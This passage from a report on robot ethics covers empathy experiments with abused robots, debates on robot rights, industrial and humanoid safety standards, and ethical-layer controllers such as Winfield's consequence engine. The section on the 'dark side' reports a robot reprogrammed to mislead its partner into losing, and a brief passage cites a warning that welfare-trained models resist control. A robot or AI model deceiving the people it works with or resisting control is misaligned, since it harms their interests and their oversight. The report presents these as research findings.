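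The sympathy was mild at most, and the evidence for it is weaker than the main comparison suggests. When participants were asked to say yes or no to whether the machine had been mistreated, the difference between conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). The robot and the laptop had different voices, and the robot hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears. Participants also sat in groups of three or four, so the 20 people in a condition were spread over only about six sessions, and one person's laugh or frown could have affected the others.

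A robot's shape seems to matter too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three 35-second videos, in which a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot, kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, or hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid.

| Average response | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger that viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
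| Guilt that viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Angry facial expressions on webcam | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger over the two more humanlike robots than over the spider, but their facial expressions showed more anger only for the two-legged one, which they also found the eeriest. The difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. The abuse differed between videos, so the effect of the robot's body cannot be separated from the effect of what people did to it.

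*Whether We Care, How We Reason* appears to draw on the same 201 people, as the number, average age and sex of the participants match exactly. It is therefore not independent confirmation, but it does show how they reasoned. Yang and colleagues scored how much more weight each person put on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, then split the sample at the median into more progressive and more traditional groups. People in both groups who watched the spider mostly treated the abuse as a property issue. Among those who watched the other robots, the more traditional group tended to judge the abuser's character ("If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"), and about 40% of them supported some form of protection. The more progressive group condemned the abuse more strongly, but often supported legal protection only if robots one day become sentient.

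Brain-imaging studies try to measure empathy for robots without relying on what people report, but they are small. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues scanned 14 people as they watched someone treat a person, a robot and an object affectionately or violently. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported the same patterns of activity for the person and the robot. But a later summary in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) says that violence to the person produced a stronger response in the right putamen, a region involved in processing emotion.

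*Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults as they looked at pictures such as a knife cutting a finger. A later part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures whether the hand was human or robotic. An earlier part was larger only for human pain, although this difference between humans and robots was not quite significant. Cross and colleagues tested whether living with a robot would narrow the gap by scanning 26 students before and after each spent five days with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with an animated face. They found no change in the students' responses to videos in which Cozmo seemed to receive painful shocks.

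In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (June 2026), Chin, Haring and colleagues showed 39 adults human and robot faces pierced by a needle. Participants rated the pain of the two differently, but activity in their prefrontal cortex did not differ significantly. With so few participants, this doesn't show that the brain responds equally to both.

None of these studies can show how the viewers will behave later. Anger at a short video is evidence that people disapprove of abuse, not that watching or committing it makes them crueller. Disapproval may not even stop people from harming a robot themselves. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the roboticist Christoph Bartneck on an experiment in which people condemned the abuse of a robot as much as that of a human. But *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*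 reports that when Bartneck and others repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant followed instructions and gave it the maximum shock.

The distress may also do lasting harm. *Improving the acceptability of social robots* notes that people who witness bullying at work have a higher risk of depression, and suggests that witnessing robot abuse could have a similar effect. But the bullying studies involved human victims. The experiments above also tested only adults, while Darling worried most about children who see older children "torture" a robot like the one they love at home.

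### Whether the robot has a claim of its own

A robot that could feel would have a claim to protection from abuse, regardless of who owned it or who was watching. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that some possible machines would deserve as much moral consideration as people do. It reasons that two beings can deserve different consideration only if they differ in a relevant way, and that only psychological and social differences are relevant, so being made of silicon rather than flesh does not matter. Some possible AI would not differ from a human being in any relevant way. The argument is persuasive about possible machines, but it does not show that any existing delivery robot can feel.

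People also cannot tell whether a robot has feelings by looking at it. In Carlson and colleagues' experiment, participants thought the Nao was more capable of emotion when the actor insulted it than when he treated it neutrally, although the robot followed the same script in both cases. Abuse itself can make a robot seem like a victim, which psychologists call the "harm-made mind" effect. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* links this effect to the belief that the harm is wrong.

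David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, thinks moral consideration should start from how people encounter and respond to another being, rather than from whether it has inner feelings. In *The Machine Question* (2012) and later work, he argues that nobody can inspect another being's mind from outside, so a test for feelings can't settle the question. Coeckelbergh's related 2010 article, *Robot rights?*, bases moral consideration on social relations. On this approach, a robot dog might deserve consideration because of its place in a family, even if it feels nothing.

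If moral standing depends on relationships with people, companies can manufacture those relationships. If people care more about a robot with two legs than one with six, a maker could raise its product's moral standing by changing the body. A purely relational view also implies that a person whom nobody cares about has no standing. Its defenders can reply that relationships only add to standing, but they then need another explanation for why that person matters.

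The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects this line of argument. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she wrote that people own robots and decide their goals, and should regard them as tools. By "slaves" she meant servants that nobody mistakes for persons, and she was not defending slavery. She argued that treating robots as persons leads people to waste care and resources on them and to blame machines for what their makers did. She has also argued that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything. Sparrow's *The march of the robot dogs* similarly criticises robot pets for encouraging their owners to deceive themselves.

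Bryson's advice would remove some of the confusion, but people can feel sorry even for a robot that nobody meant to be lovable, as the colonel did for the mine-clearer. If somebody ignored her advice and built a robot that could suffer, calling it a tool would not make its suffering unimportant.

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk deny that robots are the sort of thing that could have rights. They argue that debating the question draws attention away from biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy. This argument does not prove that protecting robots is wrong, since a legislature can deal with both facial scanning and cruelty to robot dogs in the same year. It is stronger when protecting robots conflicts with human welfare. For example, a law protecting the San Francisco security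 robot for its own sake would have helped its owner against the homeless people who accused the robot of harassing them.

In 2026 the argument extended to AI models, which can also control robots. Anthropic announced a ban on extreme cruelty towards its Claude models, though it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, denies that such systems are conscious or suffer. He also warns that protecting their welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). This is a reason for builders to be careful about what they teach a machine, but not a reason to reject a rule that binds only people, such as a ban on kicking robots in a park.

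Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). If a robot were a legal person, a company might try to blame it for an injury that the company's own engineers caused. But protection does not require personhood. Laws against cruelty to animals place duties on people without making the animals responsible for anything.

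### What each reason would require

Different reasons for protecting a robot from abuse lead to different designs and laws. These differences are clearest when an owner destroys a robot at home with nobody watching.

| Reason | Design | Law | Owner who destroys a robot in private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property and dependence | Sturdy parts, quick repair, records of damage | Penalties for damaging other people's robots, heavier where people rely on them | Permitted, unless others depend on it |
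| Spillover | Less resemblance to living things, or features that encourage kindness | A ban on cruelty to lifelike robots, if the effect is real | Forbidden |
| Vice | No features that invite cruelty | Perhaps none, since a vice need not be a crime | Wrong, but not necessarily illegal |
| Bystanders' distress | Fewer signs of pain | Limits on abuse in public, especially near children | Permitted |
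| Capacity to feel | No such robots, or reliable ways to detect and relieve suffering | Protection for every robot that can feel, however it looks | Forbidden |
| Relationships | Honesty about what the robot is, so that attachment does not rest on deception | Protection that depends on the robot's place in people's lives | Depends on who is attached to it |

Present evidence justifies enforcing ordinary laws against damage to robots, because robots are property and people depend on them. It also justifies some restraint in front of children, because seeing a robot abused can distress bystanders. The evidence that abusing robots leads people to mistreat others is too weak to support a criminal offence of cruelty to robots.

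A designer can't act on all of these reasons at once. To spare bystanders distress, the designer should make the robot fall silent when somebody hits it. But if the robot could feel, that silence would hide its suffering from anyone who might help.

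## How much protection comes from ordinary safety engineering?

Ordinary safety engineering can prevent much of the physical harm that robots do, and it needs no ethical reasoning. For example, a robot arm can be built to stop when anybody breaks a beam of light, whoever they are. Stopping in time might have prevented many of the American workplace deaths described earlier, most of which involved a robot moving under its own power.

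### Ways to stop a robot or soften its blow

The simplest protection is an emergency stop button, but engineers treat it as a backup because somebody has to notice the danger and reach it. They rely more on devices that act automatically, such as a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across the opening to a robot's work area. When a person breaks a beam, a safety controller stops the robot, which then stays still until someone resets it by hand. The manual reset guards against sudden restarts like the one that crushed the worker clearing debris from a forklift.

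Fail-safe design means that a fault leaves the machine in a harmless state. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), describes a conventional example, an emergency stop with two switches. Either switch can cut the power, so the machine still stops if one sticks. The whole chain, from button to switches, has an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 136 million hours.

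Some robots have to work within reach of people, and engineers then limit how hard they can hit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. The calculation treats the body part as a spring, and the energy of the collision must not exceed what the spring stores at the maximum permitted force:

v_max = F_max × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

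Here F_max is the maximum force for that part of the body, k is its stiffness, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed. A heavier robot must also move more slowly.

### The international standards

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. The new edition includes a binding formula for how far a robot must stay from a person, and force and pressure limits for 29 regions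 of the body. Those limits are advisory, but integrators must measure the forces and pressures of any contact they allow.

The 2025 edition also introduces a class of small, slow robots, with a moving arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm per second. The standard allows their safety controls to be less reliable than those of larger robots. Other new provisions cover limits on stopping time and distance, a safe arm position after a power failure, and protection against hackers.

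The revision drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead. An arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge can be dangerous when it holds a blade, so the integrator must assess the tool, the workpiece and the task along with the arm.

None of this applies to household robots, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The standard for personal-care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not approved it by mid-2026.

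### How far away is far enough?

A robot that monitors its separation from people slows down or stops before anyone can reach it while it is still moving. The minimum distance, S_p, is:

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is how far the person travels, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and then stops (T_s). The second is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake. S_s is the robot's stopping distance. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the person's and the robot's positions.

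Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the allowances total 0.2 metres. The last column shows the same robot with a slower sensor, which raises its reaction time to 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
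| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum separation | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

The slower sensor adds 0.52 metres because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second until the robot starts braking. Weaker brakes and less precise measurements would increase the distance further.

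The calculated distance is long enough only if the person moves no faster than assumed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace, as the speed to assume when the person's speed isn't measured. If a child ran at the robot at 3 metres per second, the 1.09 metres in the example would have to increase to 1.65 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second in a small workspace, which would reduce the distance in the example to 0.77 metres.

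*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* also gives a distance of 0.236 metres for a commercial arm, before allowances for reach and for error in locating the person. The calculation assumes that the arm, moving at 5 metres per second, stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres. But an arm that slowed evenly over that time would travel 25 centimetres, so the published distance is probably too short.

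Software delays need similar care. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the calculation must use validated worst-case delays. An AI vision system that usually finds a person in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 300 must therefore be treated as taking 300 milliseconds.

### Why stopping a humanoid is dangerous

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it can make a walking humanoid fall on someone. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warns that one that fails could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath. A humanoid's limbs can be dangerous too. A former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an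 adult's skull (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*).

A humanoid has to keep balancing to stop safely, which requires power and working software. Ding and colleagues call the resulting hole in the safety rules the "fail-passive gap". They built a 3 by 1.5 metre work area around a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, and fitted the area with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a certified safety controller. Established methods can assess this equipment up to the point where it sends the stop command. Nobody has certified what the robot does next, because that depends on the manufacturer's balancing software and on a computer that was not built for safety functions.

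Braking harder does not always help. A robot that stops too abruptly may topple, and one that has a foot in the air when the command arrives usually has to finish the step first. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest after receiving the command. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response of the whole system at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walks 1.76 metres, which is more than the width of the work area. The 1.1-second estimate looks low, because the longest delays they list add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless link takes the full time its timer allows.

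They also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. Each time, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still get through 12 trials without falling about 28% of the time. The trials therefore fall far short of showing a rate as low as one dangerous failure in 136 million hours.

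Some manufacturers try to put the robot in a safer posture. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a stop for the humanoid Digit that cuts the power only after the robot has slowed down. This is safe only if the robot is by then in a position it can hold without power. Tangermann's (2026) *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* reports that when the latest model, Digit 5, detects people, it avoids them, stops or sits down. Sitting should help because a seated robot has less far to fall, but the robot has to sit down before anything fails.

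Driverless cars pose a similar problem, because the safest response depends on the situation. Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misjudged what had happened and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

ISO is writing a standard for robots that must actively balance. According to the ISO proposal, existing standards leave out such robots in industry because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Agility, which makes the robot Digit, proposed the standard, so it has a commercial interest in the result as well as relevant experience. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics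 are being built*. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shopping centre.

South Korea may have many humanoids before it has a standard for them. In October 2026 ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that the industry expected an international standard for humanoids around 2029 at the earliest. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, including 250 Korean-made humanoids for universities and research institutes, but its humanoid safety certification centre is not due to be finished until 2030. Officials have started work on a national guideline in the meantime. Current workplace rules require protection such as fences around industrial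 robots, which is incompatible with humanoids meant to walk among people.

### What the distance cannot measure

A robot can obey every limit on distance, speed and force and still do serious harm. It can hand a child a knife slowly and gently. It can stand still and falsely tell a patient that a drug has no side effects. It can lock an elderly relative in a bedroom on its owner's orders without touching anyone. The separation formula includes the person's speed, but it has no terms for their age, what the robot is holding or saying, or why somebody gave the order.

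Force limits can miss physical abuse as well. The values in ISO/TS 15066 came from pain thresholds, so a robot could grope someone, as police suspect one did in Cologne, without pressing hard enough to exceed them. Security measures don't solve this problem either, because a password shows only that the user has permission to use the robot, and an owner who wants to lock up a relative has that permission.

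Engineers can remove some of these dangers by limiting what a robot can do. A vacuum cleaner with no arm can't pass anyone a knife, and a welding robot that can't speak can't deceive a patient. Such machines may need no programmed ethical standards. But a kitchen robot that can't hold a knife can't chop vegetables, and humanoids are appealing because they can do many different jobs. The more a robot can do, the more its safety depends on choosing the right action for the person in front of it, which is the main reason to add ethical standards to its software.

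In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety. Most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or social and ethical questions.

### Treating ethical harm as a hazard

The British standard BS 8611 extends the methods of safety engineering to this wider range of harm. BSI, the British standards body, published it in 2016 and replaced it with a new edition in March 2023. BSI (2023) defines ethical hazards as broader than physical ones, including psychological and social hazards. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress. For example, a robot arm that always stops 1.09 metres from a worker may still frighten them all day.

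BS 8611 gives designers guidance on identifying possible ethical harm over a robot's whole life and reducing the risk, much as they would with a sharp edge. The 2016 edition covers risk assessment, protective measures and design, testing, and information for users. The assessment includes the robot's effects on society, its particular use and commercial issues.

A companion robot might tell a lonely man that it misses him when he goes out. Its designer might list deception and emotional dependence as hazards, then ask how many users are likely to believe the robot and how that could harm them. The designer could remove the line, test whether users still think the robot has feelings, and explain the remaining risk to families and care staff. The commercial part of the assessment matters because the line may also keep the man paying his subscription.

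This process can reveal a problem before the robot goes on sale, but it doesn't produce a measurable limit like the 1.09 metres. There is no agreed unit for deception, so two careful designers could assess the same robot and disagree about whether the line should stay. BS 8611 is also guidance, and BSI warns that its suggested remedies may not be enough in every situation. China's draft ethics standard for humanoids is more specific. It calls for a one-click switch to turn off a robot's emotional features, as Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*. An inspector can easily check for the switch, but users who enjoy hearing that their robot misses them may never press it.

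Designers also cannot list every object a household robot might pick up, or every person who might ask for it. They can foresee a child asking for a knife, but perhaps not a visitor asking the robot to put a sleeping tablet in somebody's drink. To refuse that request, the robot needs a rule its software can apply when the request comes, and enough information to recognise what the visitor is asking it to do.

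## Can a robot check its own actions against ethical rules?

A robot can check its own actions against ethical rules, and a few laboratory robots have done so in simple settings where somebody had already specified in the software what was dangerous. A separate part of the robot's software, called an ethical layer, examines each planned action before the robot carries it out.

### How an ethical layer works

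Most robot controllers work on three levels. They turn a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, into tasks, such as opening a door, and turn each task into movements of the arm and wheels. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggested adding an ethical layer that can check proposed goals, tasks or movements.

If a visitor asks a robot to put a sleeping tablet in somebody's drink, the planner proposes to pick up the tablet, drop it in the glass and hand the glass over. The ethical layer predicts that a person will swallow a drug without knowing it. It then compares this prediction with its rules and either scores the plan or forbids it. It passes an acceptable action back to the controller, such as refusing or asking the drinker whether they want the tablet. If no option is acceptable, the layer can request more.

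The layer can predict an action's result by looking it up in a stored list or by running a simulation. A list is quick to use but covers only the situations someone put in it, while a simulation can handle new situations but needs more computing time. Other designs use logic to deduce from a set of rules whether an action is allowed.

Keeping a robot's ethical rules in a separate layer, rather than spreading them throughout the controller, makes them easier to inspect, to reuse in other robots and to change when a robot moves from a factory to a hospital. The layer also holds the data behind each decision, so it can produce a record for anyone investigating an accident. But it can only check actions using the information it receives. If the robot's camera mistakes a sleeping tablet for a sweetener, the layer will approve a drink containing the tablet.

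### Rules from logic and from ethicists

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot should act only if it can prove the action is permissible. People first choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, which has symbols for what an agent ought to do. They add facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Before acting, the robot searches for a proof that the code allows the action. If it can't settle the matter, it stops and consults people.

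Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of two robots in an intensive-care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. They compared four ethical codes and showed that only one guarantees the best outcome, in which neither robot does wrong. This result is modest because that code forbids both acts outright and the proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations. The example shows that the method runs, but not that it can handle a case nobody wrote a rule for. The method's main advantage is that a person can read the proof and see why the robot acted.

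The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson start from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns such judgments into a general principle. The program represents an action as a list of whole numbers showing how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

In one of their cases, a driver keeps drifting out of an otherwise empty lane. If the car takes control, it scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. If it leaves the driver alone, the scores are −1 and +1. Taking control is therefore better by 2 on the first duty and worse by 2 on the second. An ethicist judges that the car should take over, and the program searches for the most general principle that fits this verdict and all the earlier ones.

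Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to each of five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers (88%). One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, so the test shows agreement among ethicists at least as much as how well the program handles new cases.

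The principle it learned from six driving cases can also contradict itself. It ranks one action above another if that action does better at keeping the car in its lane, but also if it does better at preventing imminent harm. When a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, the principle therefore ranks stopping the swerve both above and below allowing it. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are too few and that more would refine the principle. Adding this case should remove the contradiction, but someone has to think of it first. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later applied the approach to a simulated robot and a real one that cared for older people.

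The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous systems, including military robots. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), it evaluates plans before the robot carries them out and blocks any that break a set constraint. Vanderelst and Winfield class Arkin's work as simulation, not a test on physical robots.

### One decision in numbers

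Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, put a simulator inside a robot's control system and called it a consequence engine. It predicts what will happen to the robot and to nearby people after each action the robot could take. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu illustrate it with a person walking towards a hole. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

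In a simplified version of their example, the robot can wait, continue and fall into the hole itself, or intercept the person by bumping into them before they reach the hole. Suppose the robot scores each action as ten times the harm to the person plus the damage to itself, then chooses the action with the lowest score. The last two columns show the results with other weights.

| Action | Harm to person | Damage to robot | Person's harm counts ten times | Equal weights | Robot's damage counts double |
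| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Continue | 10 | 10 | 110 | 20 | 30 |
| Intercept | 4 | 4 | 44 | 8 | 12 |

The robot intercepts the person when harm to the person counts ten times as much as damage to the robot, and also when the two count equally. If damage to the robot counts twice as much as harm to the person, waiting has the lowest weighted total of harm and damage, so the robot lets the person fall. The choice changes once a unit of damage to the robot counts more than one and a half times as much as a unit of harm to the person.

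The harm scores matter as much as the weights. If the person is so frail that a collision could kill them, the designer might raise the harm of interception from 4 to 10. With the original weights, the total for interception is then 104 and the total for waiting is 100, so the robot waits.

Under the rule that Winfield and colleagues wrote down, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person, however much damage it suffers. This resembles Asimov's First Law, including the duty to prevent harm that the robot didn't cause. The written rule doesn't add the scores together, but the program in their experiments used a weighted sum, with weights that gave people's safety priority.

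### Tests with small robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One acted as the rescuer and others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. An overhead tracking system gave the rescuer everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulation. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

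The rescuer avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the rescuer cut across its path, which triggered the stand-in's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole. This also worked in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs in either test.

A harder test had two stand-ins heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains that the rescuer clearly had time to save one. But it often "dithers", starting towards one stand-in and then turning towards the other until it is too late to save either. The consequence engine recalculated everything each half second and kept no memory of its previous choice. Much of the rescuer's success was due to chance,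 because small differences in timing could make the engine detect the danger to one stand-in first.

The researchers left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists should write it. That makes sense for a choice between a child and an adult, but this robot would have stopped dithering if it had finished each rescue it started. A reader commented under Winfield's post that Asimov had thought of this. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing a tie picks an option at random and sticks to it. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence that machines can't handle moral dilemmas.

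*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments with two Naos, the small humanoids from the cookie and lifeboat studies. One Nao had an ethical layer and the other played a person. Two small tables marked places to walk to, and the researchers designated one as dangerous.

| Situation | What the robot did |
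| --- | --- |
| The robot was heading for the dangerous table, with no order and nobody at risk | Went to the safe table |
| The "person" ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The "person" walked towards the dangerous table | Blocked the way |
| The "person" ordered it to one table, then walked towards the other, which was dangerous | Blocked the way, then carried out the order |

The same code produced all four results, so Asimov's ranking of his laws can work in a program. The test conditions were very easy, though. The layer assumed that the "person" would walk in a straight line towards whichever table they were facing, and the "person" moved at no more than 3 centimetres per second, while the robot could manage 8. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. That is more than 50 times the stand-in's speed, and a person walking that fast would cover 1.6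 metres between the layer's updates, which came about once a second.

To avoid needless switching, this version also intervened only if the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, on a scale where a person's safety runs from 0 to 1. The experiments never had two people in danger at once. If two rescues scored equally, this margin could stop the layer from choosing either, and the robot would carry on with its original task.

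### The same machinery can do harm

An ethical layer has to predict what people will do and what will hurt them, and a robot could also use those predictions against them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A Nao robot with an ethical layer helped a second Nao, which played the part of a person, choose the correct one of two buttons. A very small change to the values the program assigned to outcomes made the robot compete with its partner, and another such change made it mislead its partner into losing.

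Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineers can't prevent this kind of misuse and that legislation is needed. A manufacturer could have each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disable any robot that fails the check. They considered this feasible but doubted it would deter a determined designer or hacker.

The warning also applies to robots without an ethical layer. A delivery robot that predicts where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them already has some of the ability needed to get in their way. The experiment is therefore a good reason to control who can change a robot's rules, but a weaker reason to build robots without ethical rules.

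### What a proof can guarantee

A robot that behaves well in 33 runs may still fail in the next one. Formal verification offers stronger evidence because it proves mathematically that software meets a precisely stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of the software for one that breaks the requirement.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in a form that their model checker could analyse, and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares containing a robot, two people and a hole. They couldn't prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. One of the people never fell, but the other did about 72% of the time. They did prove the narrower result that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to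 believe that this person had fallen in. A "belief" here is just a statement stored in the robot's memory.

They then tested the engine on four abstract actions instead of the grid. Each action could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, since the person and the robot could each fall into the hole or be in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action, or 65,536 for all four. The model checker covered every one. It proved that the engine picks an action predicted to put the person in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It also proved that the engine picks an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is at least as bad under the engine's priorities.

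These proofs cover the whole decision procedure, but they depend on accurate perception. If a robot misidentifies a child in its camera feed as a shadow, its memory will contain no child in danger, and it can drive into the child without contradicting the theorem. Starship blamed a similar misreading for the collision in Tallinn.

The engine also depends on its simulator to make accurate predictions. It considers only one action at a time, so it could let the robot move into a position from which every next move hurts somebody. The proof doesn't cover the program that controlled the e-pucks, because Dennis and colleagues verified their own reconstruction of it.

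In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Dennis, Fisher and others proved that their software never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical if it has an ethical one. If it has no ethical plan, it chooses the least unethical one. The guarantee doesn't cover ethical problems the software hasn't identified.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that full verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex robots, partly because of their size and partly because some components, such as those that learn, don't use explicit symbols. This strengthens the case for putting the ethical rules in a separate layer, because engineers may be able to prove that a small set of rules works as intended even if they can only test the vision system that supplies its information.

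### Conflict, harm and the choice of values

Critics of coded rules point out that rules conflict. According to Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 paper, the Andersons rejected Asimov's laws for this reason and instead proposed four duties for medical robots: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources fairly. The order of these duties can change from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a designer could reorder Asimov's laws in the same way, so conflict is not a weakness specific to his laws.

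Reordering the rules can't decide between two people in equal danger, because both have a claim under the same rule. Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results also has limits, since Anderson and Anderson proved in earlier work that such sums can't capture every relationship between duties. Bringsjord's group took a different approach in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), which puts into logic a principle that can permit an action with a harmful side effect, provided the harm is neither the aim nor the means and the good outweighs it. This richer logic is harder for a computer to use. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler explain in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that it needs new methods for finding proofs automatically.

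A subtler problem arises when someone breaks a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate it with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon ought to perform a life-saving operation. If he is going to operate, he ought to tell the patient that he will. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't operate. Standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell the patient he will operate and that he ought not to.

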